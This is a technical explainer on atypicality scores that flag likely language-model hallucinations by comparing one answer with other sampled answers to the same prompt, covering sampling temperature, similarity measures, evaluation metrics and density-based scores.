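# Atypicality Scores for Model Answers: Judging One Output Against Other Samples for the Same Prompt

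## What it means for an answer to be unusual in its batch

An atypicality score measures how much one answer from a language model differs from the other answers the same model gave to the same prompt. Its main use is catching hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. Computing the score requires only several answers to the same prompt, without a reference answer or access to the model's internals.

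The replies differ because the program that runs the model picks each token (a word or a piece of one) partly at random. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program draws from those probabilities after adjusting them by a setting called temperature. Suppose the candidates are "Paris" at 0.6, "Lyon" at 0.3 and "Marseille" at 0.1. At temperature 1, the program uses those odds unchanged. At temperature 0.5, it squares the three numbers and rescales them to add up to one, which raises "Paris" to 0.78. At temperature 2, it takes square roots before rescaling, and "Paris" drops to 0.47. At temperature 0, it always takes the top token, so ten repetitions give ten copies of one text. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) points out that every score built from samples then degenerates.

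A batch is the set of n answers sampled from one model for one prompt, and the target answer is the one being judged. The target may or may not belong to the batch. For example, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs*, generate a default answer at temperature zero and judge it against a separate batch sampled at a higher temperature.

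Suppose an invented batch of ten answers to "What is the capital of France?" contains six "Paris", three "Lyon" and one "Marseille". "Marseille" is the most unusual answer, "Paris" is the most typical, and "Lyon" falls in between. The crudest measure of this is the vote share, the fraction of the batch that gives the same answer as the target, which is 0.6 for "Paris", 0.3 for "Lyon" and 0.1 for "Marseille".

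### One answer, or the whole question

Entropy, the standard measure of spread, describes the batch as a whole. For the same ten answers it is 1.3 bits, compared with 0 for a unanimous batch and 3.3 for ten different answers. Entropy can indicate that the question is risky, but it doesn't help in choosing among the answers, because it is the same whether the target is "Paris" or "Marseille".

Question-level uncertainty is one score for the whole batch, and it is high when the answers disagree. Answer-level confidence is a score for a single answer, and it is high when that answer is typical of its batch. An atypicality score is answer-level confidence with the sign reversed. Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference between uncertainty and confidence with a model whose predictions for some input follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The variance σ² measures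 uncertainty and depends only on the input. The confidence of a particular prediction y can be measured by −|y − μ|/σ, the negative z-score, which falls as y moves away from the mean.

In that illustration, the two numbers are separate. With a mean of 100, a prediction of 102 when σ is 1 and a prediction of 120 when σ is 10 both have confidence −2, although the variance is a hundred times larger in the second case. Scores for text rarely separate the two this well. In a batch of ten different answers, every answer has a vote share of 0.1, and in a unanimous batch, every answer has a vote share of 1. An answer's vote share therefore depends on how much the whole batch disagrees as well as on how that answer compares with the others. Such a score can seem good at identifying correct answers even if it mostly distinguishes easy questions from hard ones.

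The literature's terms are inconsistent, so a reader has to check each time whether a score belongs to a prompt or to a particular answer. Lin and colleagues write U(x) for the uncertainty of a prompt x and C(x, s) for the confidence in an answer s, and *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) keeps this distinction. Phillips and colleagues call the two "global" and "local" uncertainty. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, use "uncertainty" for both and distinguish them by whether the score belongs to a query or to a query–answer pair. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the distinction between uncertainty and confidence with the capital of France, but then treats the two words as antonyms for practical reasons.

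### Unusual compared with what?

An output can be unusual relative to the training data. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023) use "atypicality" in this sense in *Beyond Confidence*. For a classifier, they define the atypicality of an input x as −max_y log P(X = x | Y = y), which is large when x would be a rare example of every class y, as a picture of an origami hog might be. For language models, they instead use the negative log-likelihood of the prompt or the label. They found that predictions on atypical inputs were less accurate and more overconfident. This kind of atypicality is mostly a property of the question, so a prompt about an obscure village can be highly atypical even when all ten answers to it are identical.

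An answer can also be unusual in the sense that the model assigns it a low probability. The product of its token probabilities is the likelihood of that exact string, but many strings can express the same meaning. Suppose the 0.6 for Paris is split evenly over four phrasings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", at 0.15 each, while Lyon is always phrased as the single word "Lyon", at 0.3. The most probable string is then "Lyon", although Paris is twice as probable as Lyon when all phrasings are counted.

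Another difficulty is that the most probable outcome can be atypical. In information theory, the typical set is roughly the set of sequences one should expect to see when drawing from a random process. Formally, it contains the sequences whose average negative log-probability per symbol is within a small margin of the entropy rate, the process's average information per symbol. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) gives the classic example of 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence is 100 heads. It is about eleven million times likelier than any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails, but there are more than 10²⁸ such sequences and only one with all heads. The most probable sequence is therefore outside the typical set, and anyone who saw it would have reason to doubt that the coin lands heads only 60% of the time.

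A model's most probable text can also be atypical. Meister and colleagues cite translation experiments in which the most probable output was usually the empty string. In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) had people rate stories and summaries produced by several generation methods. The best-rated texts had an information content close to the model's entropy, while the poorly rated ones tended to be too probable. They caution that the typical set is only an analogy here, because ordinary language models do not meet the mathematical conditions (stationarity and ergodicity) that its definition requires. Still, the analogy is reason enough not to assume that a highly probable text is typical, let alone good.

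The atypicality scores defined at the start compare the target with the other samples using a similarity function, a rule for how close two answers are in wording, meaning or behaviour. Because the batch is sampled from the model's own probabilities, this comparison roughly estimates how much probability the model places on the answer and its near neighbours. If the similarity function rates the four phrasings of Paris as close, they count together and Paris is the most typical answer. The score is always relative to one model and one prompt. "Lyon" is a minority answer in the example, but it could be the most typical answer in a batch from a model that reliably gets this fact about France wrong.

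### The premise that links typical to true

Treating a typical answer as more likely to be right assumes that there are many ways to be wrong and few ways to be right, so correct answers should cluster while wrong ones scatter. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) attributes this pattern to the training data, with well-supported answers clustering tightly and guesses spreading out. It adds that every sample comes from the same model weights, so a systematic mistake appears in all the samples and does not average out.

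This is an empirical claim that could be false for a given model and task. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) turns it into three statements that a statistical test can reject. Each compares an average similarity for correct answers with one for wrong answers. The table evaluates the statements on the running batch, with similarity 1 for two answers that name the same city and 0 otherwise. The last column shows the results if Lyon were the capital.

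| Statement | Which averages it compares | Paris correct | If Lyon were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim-Correct | correct answers to other correct ones, against wrong answers to correct ones | 1.00 against 0.00 | 1.00 against 0.00 |
| Sim-Separate | correct answers among themselves, against wrong answers among themselves | 1.00 against 0.50 | 1.00 against 0.71 |
| Sim-Any | correct answers to all others, against wrong answers to all others | 0.56 against 0.17 | 0.22 against 0.48 |

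Sim-Correct and Sim-Separate still hold when most answers are wrong, as long as the correct answers agree with one another. Only Sim-Any reverses in that case. Sim-Any is also the one that matters in practice, because it alone suggests a score that can be computed without knowing which answers are correct.

Xiao and colleagues tested the statements on eight datasets covering question answering, summarisation and translating questions into SQL database queries. They drew 30 answers per item, five at each of six temperatures, and mostly measured similarity by shared words. The average results for each dataset supported all three statements, though support for Sim-Any was weaker than for the other two.

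That is decent evidence, but an average over the whole dataset can overstate support for the premise. If easy questions produce similar, correct answers and hard questions produce varied, wrong ones, correct answers will have higher similarity overall even if similarity is useless within any single question. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that scores have to work question by question, and they repeated the test on smaller and smaller groups of questions. On Natural Questions, a hard set of factual questions, they had to pool about five questions per group before Sim-Any reached statistical significance in 60% of the groups, partly because there is little data per question. They also found weaker support in a model fine-tuned for SQL than in one that worked from a few examples, and suggest that fine-tuning may make wrong answers less varied. But the two models also had different origins,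 so the comparison doesn't show whether fine-tuning caused the difference.

Wrong answers don't always scatter. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 multiple-choice problems that all 37 models got wrong, and the models chose the same wrong option more often than random guessing would predict. *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that refine a whole text in steps, reports 78 questions with a stable wrong answer. For nearly all of them, the answer was the same in all 20 runs.

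### How to tell whether a score works

Testing a score requires labeling each answer correct (1) or incorrect (0). Lin and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo compare each answer with a reference answer and rate it from 0 to 1, and they counted ratings above 0.7 as correct. A human check found that about 95% of these labels were right. Xiao and colleagues ran the SQL queries and compared the results, which is among the most reliable ways to label answers. For question answering, they required enough word overlap with the reference. This is a little worrying when the score being tested also relies on word overlap, because a correct answer in unusual wording then looks atypical and is also marked wrong.

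When answers are labeled correct or wrong, the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If two correct answers have confidence 0.9 and 0.4, and two wrong ones have 0.5 and 0.2, three of the four correct–wrong pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a lower value means that wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than correct ones. In the running batch, the vote share orders all 24 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 1. If Lyon were the capital, the vote share would order only 3 of 21 pairs correctly, and its AUROC would be 0.14.

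AUROC depends heavily on where the pairs of answers come from. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first question are correct, and all ten have a score of one. Only one answer to the second is correct, and all ten have a score of zero. The pooled AUROC, computed over all twenty answers together, is 0.9. Within either question it is 0.5, because every answer has the same score. The within-question AUROC is the average of the values for each question, leaving out questions whose answers are all correct or all wrong. Only the within-question AUROC measures whether a score can pick the better of two answers to the same question. Lin and colleagues compute AUROC on one answer per question at a time and average over the answers, so every pair spans two different questions.

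The other common measure is AUARC, the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, which suits a system that may decline to answer. To compute it, we remove the least trusted answers one by one, record the accuracy of those that remain at each step, and average the results. With the same four answers, keeping all of them gives an accuracy of 1/2. Dropping the answer scored 0.2 gives 2/3, dropping the one scored 0.4, which is correct, gives 1/2 again, and the last answer is correct, which gives 1. The average is 0.67. A score that ranked every correct answer above every wrong one would reach 0.79 on these answers, and a random score would average 0.5, the plain accuracy.

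Those two bounds depend on the difficulty of the task, so an AUARC is hard to interpret without them. When Lin and colleagues ran OPT, an older and weaker model, on Natural Questions, random rejection gave an AUARC of 8.6% and perfect rejection only 29.7%. For LLaMA 2 on CoQA, a dataset of questions about a supplied passage, random rejection gave 78.7%.

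## Drawing the batch and measuring how similar two answers are

Computing an atypicality score starts with two choices: how to draw the batch, and how to measure the similarity of two answers in it.

### Sampling at a chosen temperature

The usual way to draw a batch is to send the same prompt n times at a temperature above zero and keep every reply. The temperature acts on the logits, the raw scores that the model computes for all the tokens in its vocabulary. If l_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, the program draws token i with probability

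p_i = exp(l_i / T) / Σ_m exp(l_m / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. As T grows without limit, all tokens become equally likely and the text turns into gibberish.

If the temperature is too low, the answers in the batch agree more than the model's probabilities warrant. *HACK* (2025), which measured certainty by how little the meanings in a batch varied, found more hallucinations that looked certain at temperature 0.5 than at 1 in the Mistral models. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) says that a high temperature adds noise unrelated to the model's uncertainty, but its results don't identify a best setting. It uses sampled completions to sort chains of reasoning into more and less reliable groups, whose accuracy differed by 23, 17, 22 and 14 percentage points at temperatures 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, respectively.

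Temperature can also affect accuracy. When Lin and colleagues lowered it from the default to 0.5, LLaMA's accuracy rose from 61% to 74% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 24% to 41% on Natural Questions. The accuracy of gpt-3.5-turbo on TriviaQA barely changed. Newer models may also be less sensitive to temperature. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions with four recent open-weight models. The share of questions with complete recall changed by less than half a percentage point, so sampling models like these at temperature 1 sacrifices almost no accuracy.

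Some researchers, including Xiao and colleagues, sample at several temperatures instead of choosing one. *SIMBA UQ* (2025) does the same, and suggests that the high-temperature answers could serve only as a comparison group for the low-temperature ones, which are more likely to be correct. However, a mixed batch no longer estimates the model's probabilities at any particular temperature.

### Duplicates and beam search

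Duplicates in a batch of independent samples help estimate how likely the model is to give each answer. If six of ten answers are "Paris", the estimated probability of "Paris" is 0.6. Deleting the repeats would leave one "Paris", one "Lyon" and one "Marseille", with no way to tell that "Marseille" was the unusual answer.

Still, generating six copies of the same word wastes compute. *Semantic Density* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2024) uses diverse beam search instead. Ordinary beam search extends several partial answers in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. The diverse version divides them into groups and steers later groups away from what was selected in earlier ones, so it tends to return answers that are both probable and different. *Semantic Density* then removes any remaining duplicates and weights each distinct answer by the probability the model assigns to it, rather than by how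 often it appears.

This requires access to token probabilities, which not every provider offers. The weights also differ from true frequencies, because Qiu and Miikkulainen take the L-th root of the probability of an answer with L tokens so that long answers are not penalised. An eight-token sentence with probability 0.01 then has a weight of 0.56, while a one-token answer with probability 0.3 has a weight of 0.3, even though independent sampling would produce the short answer thirty times as often. The probabilities an inference program returns may also ignore the temperature setting. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) notes that its log-probabilities come from the raw distribution, regardless of the sampling temperature.

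### Whether users can still set the temperature

Users can't set the temperature for many reasoning models, which work through a chain of thought before answering. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet no longer supports temperature or the related settings top_p and top_k, which restrict the draw to the most probable tokens. OpenRouter gives the same notice for Claude Opus 4.7.

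Users have worked out which sampling settings OpenAI's models accept on the company's developer forum. According to a table in the thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, reasoning models generally allow no sampling settings, but GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when its reasoning effort is "none". In another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user requested a temperature of 0.1 from GPT-5-nano and got an error message that the model supports only the default of 1.

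Experimenters should still be able to draw a batch from such models by repeating the request at the default setting. But they can't adjust how much the answers vary, or follow Phillips and colleagues in judging a temperature-zero answer against the batch, so the target has to be an ordinary random sample. If a service returns an error for a forbidden setting, the experiment stops. OpenRouter instead ignores the setting, so someone who asks for temperature zero may get a random sample without noticing.

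### Exact match and word overlap

Let s(a, b) be the similarity of answers a and b, where 1 means the same and 0 means entirely different. The simplest similarity function extracts a final answer from each, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. If g(a) is the final answer extracted from a, then s(a, b) = 1 when g(a) = g(b), and 0 otherwise.

Exact match works well only when each answer has one standard form. Lin and colleagues give the question "What city was Zeus the patron god of?" with the answers "Olympia", "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece" and "Corinth". The first two agree, but a literal comparison treats all three as different. A better extraction rule could pull "Olympia" out of the sentence, but extraction alone wouldn't match "GCC" with "Gulf Cooperation Council".

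Jaccard similarity gives partial credit for shared words. If A and B are the sets of words in the two answers, then

s(a, b) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of words they share divided by the number of different words they use altogether. "Olympia" shares one word with the eight-word sentence about Olympia, so their similarity is 1/8. If another answer were "Zeus was the patron god of Corinth, Greece", it would share seven of nine words with that sentence and score 0.78. Word overlap therefore puts the two incompatible sentences much closer together than the two answers that agree. It also ignores word order and barely registers negation, so "he was walking" and "he was not walking" have a similarity of 0.75.

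Word overlap also understates similarity when people have many ways to say the same thing. Lin and colleagues show ten answers to a question about how a man was travelling, including "by foot", "walking", "walked" and "with his own feet". All ten are correct and mean the same thing, yet 35 of the 45 pairs have no word in common.

### Entailment and non-contradiction

A natural language inference (NLI) classifier is a model trained to decide whether one text entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Lin and colleagues use DeBERTa-large, which is far smaller than the language models it helps to judge, and place the question in front of each answer so that the classifier has the context. It outputs three logits, which a formula like the one for sampling turns into probabilities p_e for entailment, p_n for neutral and p_c for contradiction. Lin and colleagues build two similarity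 functions from them:

- entailment: s(a, b) = p_e
- non-contradiction: s(a, b) = 1 − p_c

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, the non-contradiction similarity equals p_e + p_n. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give p_e = 0.67, p_n = 0.24 and p_c = 0.09, so the entailment similarity is 0.67 and the non-contradiction similarity is 0.91. The two similarities differ most for unrelated answers, which are neutral.

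Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference between entailment and non-contradiction with a question about why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating. The reference answer is "close quarters and poor hygiene". The model's ten answers include "There's no cure", "a large flock of birds", "Soldiers returning from battle" and the unfinished "because they were". Most of them are poor, but hardly any contradict each other, since a plague can have many causes. Non-contradiction therefore makes the model look as if it had settled on an answer, while entailment shows that the answers have little in common. Lin and colleagues also asked for the lead singer of the Stylistics and got ten different names. Because only one name can be right, entailment, non-contradiction and word overlap all showed the disagreement.

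Entailment can be too strict, though. *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation* (Da, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two answers to the question "How many students became heroes?" One answer lists three students by name, and the other is "Three students became heroes". The answers are compatible, but their entailment similarity and word overlap are both close to zero. Da and colleagues propose using a language model to rewrite vague answers so that their claims are explicit, which is related to splitting long answers into claims. Non-contradiction would probably do better on this pair because it counts compatible answers as similar, which is also why it does worse on the Athens batch.

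Qiu and Miikkulainen define the expected squared distance between two answers as p_c + p_n/2, so the squared distance is 1 for contradictory answers and 1/2 for unrelated ones. Subtracting this from 1 gives p_e + p_n/2, which is the average of the entailment and non-contradiction similarities. In the example with logits 2, 1 and 0, this average is 0.79.

Running the classifier doesn't take very long. Twenty distinct answers make 380 ordered pairs, which took Lin and colleagues about 0.8 seconds per question, compared with 2 to 11 seconds to generate the answers with the open models. The method does need some labelled data, because they used 1,000 calibration questions to choose the classifier's own temperature from seven values between 0.1 and 7.

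### What averaging the two directions loses

Entailment has a direction. "Olympia, Greece" entails "Greece", but "Greece" doesn't entail "Olympia, Greece". Many scores need a single number per pair, so Lin and colleagues average the two directions:

w(a, b) = (s(a, b) + s(b, a)) / 2.

Averaging the entailment probabilities from the two directions gives a similarity of 0.5 both for a pair with probabilities of 1 and 0 and for a pair with 0.5 in each direction. The reader therefore can't tell from the average whether one answer is more specific than the other or the classifier was uncertain.

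Averaging entailment scores in both directions can favour vague answers. Suppose the batch for the Zeus question is "Olympia, Greece", "Corinth, Greece" and "Greece", and the classifier is perfect. Each city entails "Greece", but "Greece" entails neither city, and neither city entails the other. "Greece" therefore has a similarity of 0.5 to both other answers, while each city has 0.5 to "Greece" and 0 to the other city. This makes "Greece" the most typical answer, although it isn't a city.

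A stricter alternative is to count two answers as equivalent only if each entails the other. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) requires an entailment probability above 0.5 in both directions, which would keep "Greece" separate from both cities. But this makes similarity yes-or-no again, even though "Olympia" and "Greece" are partly similar. Grouping answers this way also assumes that if a matches b and b matches c, then a matches c. Lin and colleagues point out that a classifier's judgments are not guaranteed to satisfy this.

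Da and colleagues keep both directions of entailment. They treat the answers as points in a network, with an arrow each way between every pair, weighted by the entailment probability in that direction plus the word overlap. From this network they compute an uncertainty value for the whole batch, which doesn't show which answer is unusual.

### Cosine similarity of embeddings

An embedding model, or encoder, turns each answer into a vector. If u and v are the vectors for answers a and b, their cosine similarity is

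s(a, b) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The encoder processes each answer only once, so a batch of twenty needs 20 runs instead of 380.

The trouble comes from contrastive training, which adjusts the encoder so that related texts get nearby vectors. Texts are usually related because they share a topic and vocabulary. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, argues that a wrong answer with the same wording and structure as the right one therefore ends up close to it. For example, he predicts that for the question about Australia's capital, the direction from the question's vector to the answer's does not distinguish "Sydney" from "Canberra". In a longer answer, the sentence template accounts for most of the vector, and the detail that makes the answer true or false contributes little.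 "The treaty was signed in 1912" and "The treaty was signed in 1921" should therefore lie close together, although at most one of them is true.

Marín tested this on 212 questions, each with a correct answer and a false one that a non-expert wrote from memory. The average cosine similarity between the correct and false answers was 0.72 to 0.92, depending on the encoder. When a language model wrote the false answers, the average was 0.86 to 0.96. If a false answer scores 0.9 out of 1 against the correct one, it is hard to tell a wrong answer from a rephrased correct one by similarity.

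Marín also tried to identify the false answers by comparing each answer with its question. On TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, cosine similarity had an AUROC of 0.365, so the false answers tended to be closer to the question than the true ones. An NLI classifier did worse, at 0.311. A classifier trained on the embeddings reached 0.731, but Marín attributes this to style, since the true answers are longer and more hedged. Atypicality scores compare answers with one another, so these figures don't measure them. The high similarity between true and false answers is more relevant, but all the human-written false answers came from one person, and Marín calls the general claim a working hypothesis.

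Embeddings can also place two phrasings of the same fact far apart, because the meaning of a short answer often depends on the question. If the question is whether some characters were nice to the other animals, "no" and "They were mean to the other animals" give the same answer, but without the question, "no" could be a reply to anything. Qiu and Miikkulainen avoid embeddings partly because existing encoders can embed a question and answer together as one text, but can't embed the answer given the question. When the two are embedded together, every text in the batch starts with the same words, which probably raises all the similarities. An NLI classifier processes both answers at once, so it can compare their dates or names directly.

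Embeddings can still be useful for judging a batch. *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026) found that hallucinated answers are less tightly grouped in embedding space than genuine ones. The paper found this signal in the whole set of responses rather than in individual points, and it used a single embedding model and factual, time-sensitive questions.

### Comparing programs by what they do

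Two programs can look completely different and do the same thing, so it makes more sense to run them than to compare their text. If X is a set of test inputs, the similarity of programs a and b can be the fraction of inputs on which their outputs agree:

s(a, b) = (number of inputs x in X with a(x) = b(x)) / |X|.

The measured similarity of two programs depends on the inputs used to compare them. Suppose one program counts every year divisible by 4 as a leap year, and another handles century years correctly. They agree on 1996, 2001, 2012 and 2023, so their similarity on those four inputs is 1, and only an input such as 1900 reveals the difference. The opposite error occurs when a task has several valid outputs. If the task is to return any shortest route between two points, two correct programs may return different routes and seem to disagree.

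The variety of behaviours can also be large. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) sampled programs from GPT-4o at temperature 1 for 175 coding problems and grouped equivalent programs. The average entropy across these groups rose from 1.22 with five samples to 2.23 with thirty, and grew much more slowly after that. Some increase was inevitable because five samples can't show more than five behaviours. Still, the increase means that a program with no match among five samples may have several among thirty.

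### Why the choice of similarity matters

Lin and colleagues combined three similarity functions with several scores and found that the choice of similarity function generally mattered more than the choice of score. The table shows some of their AUROC values for two answer-level scores, Degree (an answer's average similarity to the batch) and Eccentricity (its distance from the batch's centre).

| Model and dataset (Degree / Eccentricity) | Non-contradiction | Word overlap | Entailment |
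|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, Natural Questions | 0.73 / 0.72 | 0.82 / 0.81 | 0.84 / 0.83 |
| LLaMA, TriviaQA | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.91 / 0.90 | 0.95 / 0.94 |
| LLaMA, CoQA | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.85 / 0.85 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, Natural Questions | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.64 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.69 |

For LLaMA on Natural Questions, switching from non-contradiction to entailment raises the AUROC by about 0.11, while switching from Eccentricity to Degree raises it by about 0.01. On CoQA, however, Degree beats Eccentricity by 0.08 with non-contradiction.

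With gpt-3.5-turbo on Natural Questions, non-contradiction performs slightly better than entailment, so Lin and colleagues overstate their results a little when they conclude that entailment consistently performs best. The more sophisticated tool isn't always better either. For LLaMA on the same dataset, plain word overlap beats non-contradiction by 0.09. *SIMBA UQ* recommends similarity functions that treat answers as sets of tokens, as Jaccard does, though it presents this as its authors' experience. The best choice probably depends on the kind of question. Word overlap is at less of a disadvantage when the answer is a name that people can state in only a few ways, and non-contradiction is riskiest for "why" questions like the one about Athens.

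These AUROC values come from comparing answers to different questions, so they don't show which similarity function best separates right from wrong answers to the same question.

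## Scores from closeness to the other answers

Given a similarity function, the simplest measure of how typical an answer is is its average similarity to the whole batch, which Lin and colleagues call Degree. Nearest-neighbour density and semantic density also score an answer by its closeness to other answers, but they differ in which answers count and how much.

### Degree

Number the n answers in the batch, and let w_ij be the similarity of answers i and j, averaged over the two directions. These values form an n × n table W, which is symmetric because w_ij = w_ji. Each answer has similarity 1 to itself. The sum of row j,

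D_jj = w_j1 + w_j2 + … + w_jn,

is the total similarity of answer j to the batch, and D_jj / n is its confidence. To get an atypicality score, subtract this from 1. The name comes from graph theory. If the answers are points and the similarities are the weights of the lines between them, D_jj is the total weight of the lines at point j, known as its degree.

In the running example, suppose the similarity is 1 for two answers that name the same city and 0 otherwise. The row for a "Paris" answer then has six ones and four zeros, so its confidence is 0.6. "Lyon" gets 0.3 and "Marseille" gets 0.1. These are the vote shares, as they would be for any batch, because the average of a row of ones and zeros is the fraction of answers that match.

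The score of 0.1 for "Marseille" comes entirely from its match with itself. Because of this self-match, an answer in the batch always scores at least 1/n, while a target produced separately can score 0. Leaving out the self-match gives (D_jj − 1)/(n − 1), which is 0.56, 0.22 and 0 for the three cities. This doesn't change the order within the batch, but it matters when comparing a batch member with a separate target.

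Counting partial similarity can change which answer ranks first. Suppose we ask when a bridge opened and get four answers of "1932", three of "1925" and three of "the 1920s". "1925" entails "the 1920s" but not the reverse, so a perfect classifier gives the pair an entailment of 0.5, averaged over the two directions. The Degree of "1932" is 0.4, while each of the other answers gets (3 + 3 × 0.5)/10 = 0.45. "1932" therefore has the largest vote share but the lowest Degree. That seems reasonable here, since six of the ten answers agree on the decade. But the same partial credit made "Greece" the most typical answer to the question about Zeus's city, with a Degree of 0.67 against 0.5 for each city.

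Even contradictory answers can have quite similar embeddings. If any two different cities had a cosine similarity of 0.7, Degree would equal 0.7 + 0.3 × vote share, so the three cities would get 0.88, 0.79 and 0.73. The order is unchanged, but an answer with one vote in ten gets a confidence of 0.73. Since this background similarity can vary between questions, a Degree of 0.8 may be high for one question and low for another. Lin and colleagues warn that raw Degree values are hard to interpret and recommend calibrating them, which means using labelled answers to convert each value into a probability of being correct.

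### Vote share and self-consistency

Majority voting amounts to choosing the answer with the highest Degree under exact match. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled many chains of reasoning for each problem, extracted the final answer a_i from each, and chose the answer a with the largest count

Σ_i 1[a_i = a],

where the bracketed term is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Dividing the count by the number of chains gives the vote share. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, voting over 40 chains raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%.

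The vote uses only each chain's final answer, so a chain that reaches 18 through two cancelling mistakes gets the same score as one that reaches 18 through correct reasoning.

*Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes the vote as a Monte Carlo estimate, which uses random samples to estimate the probability of each answer. With more samples, the winner of the vote more often matched the model's most probable answer. More samples therefore give a better estimate of what the model tends to answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

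Small batches give only rough estimates of these probabilities. If an answer has probability p, the standard error of its vote share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.6, that is about 0.15 with ten samples and 0.08 with forty. An answer with probability 0.1 doesn't appear in about 35% of ten-answer batches, so whether a rare answer gets one vote or none is mostly luck.

With graded similarity, Degree estimates the expected similarity between the target a and a fresh answer from the model:

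Σ_b p(b) s(a, b),

where the sum runs over every possible answer b. If the similarity is all-or-nothing, this is just the probability that the model gives the target's answer.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Instead of using the whole batch, we can ask how far the target is from the few answers most like it. Phillips and colleagues turn each answer i into an embedding x_i and compute

L(i) = (1/k) Σ_{j in N_k(i)} ‖x_i − x_j‖,

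where N_k(i) contains the k nearest other answers. A large L(i) means that the answer is isolated, so this is already an atypicality score. They use k = 5 with batches of 20. Before measuring distances, they scale the embeddings to length 1 and use principal component analysis to compress them to the 15 dimensions in which the batch varies most.

To see the effect of k, suppose the distance between two answers in the running batch is 0 if they name the same city and 1 otherwise.

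| k | Paris (6 answers) | Lyon (3 answers) | Marseille (1 answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1 |

With k = 2, each "Lyon" has two identical neighbours, so it looks as typical as "Paris". Every answer in a cluster of more than k identical answers gets a score of 0, even if another cluster is much larger. With k = 5 and a batch of 20, six copies of a wrong answer get the same score as twelve copies of the right one, whereas degree would give them 0.3 and 0.6. The score takes every other answer into account only when k = n − 1, and it then ranks these answers in exactly the reverse order of vote share.

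Real embeddings rarely produce exact ties, but differences in wording may break the tie. Suppose the twelve correct answers are phrased differently, so that each one's five nearest neighbors are 0.2 away on average, while the six wrong answers are identical. The wrong answers then have the lower atypicality score. Phillips and colleagues show a batch for a trivia question with clusters for the correct answer, "Indonesia", and for "Not specified" and "Unknown entity". Most of the batch had high local density, so density was little help in choosing among the clusters. They say that Degree also works less well when there are several dense clusters.

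An advantage of a small k is that distant answers don't affect the score. Moving "Marseille" further away would lower the average similarity of every "Paris" answer but wouldn't change that answer's distance to its five nearest neighbours.

Phillips and colleagues also tried measuring density by the volume of an answer's Voronoi cell, which doesn't require choosing k. The cell is the region closer to that answer than to any other, so an isolated answer has a large cell. Calculating the volume requires too much computation in many dimensions, so they compressed the embeddings further, typically to three dimensions, and approximated it. They kept the nearest-neighbour distance for their final score because it did relatively well in their statistical tests.

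### Semantic density

Qiu and Miikkulainen adapt kernel density estimation, a standard way to estimate how concentrated a distribution is around a point. Each sample makes a contribution that shrinks with its distance from the point, and the kernel is the function that converts distance into contribution. To score a target answer, their method goes through these steps:

1. Generate M distinct reference answers with diverse beam search, and record the probability p_i that the model assigns to each.
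2. Give reference i the weight q_i = p_i^(1/L_i), where L_i is its number of tokens.
3. Use the NLI classifier's probabilities of contradiction and neutral to compute the expected squared distance between the target and each reference, d_i² = p_c + p_n/2.
4. Compute the kernel K_i = 1 − d_i².
5. Take the weighted average, SD = Σ q_i K_i / Σ q_i.

The squared distances treat each answer as a vector of length 1/2. Equivalent answers have the same vector, unrelated answers have perpendicular vectors, and contradictory answers have vectors pointing in opposite directions. The method calculates the expected distance directly from the classifier's probabilities, without computing the vectors.

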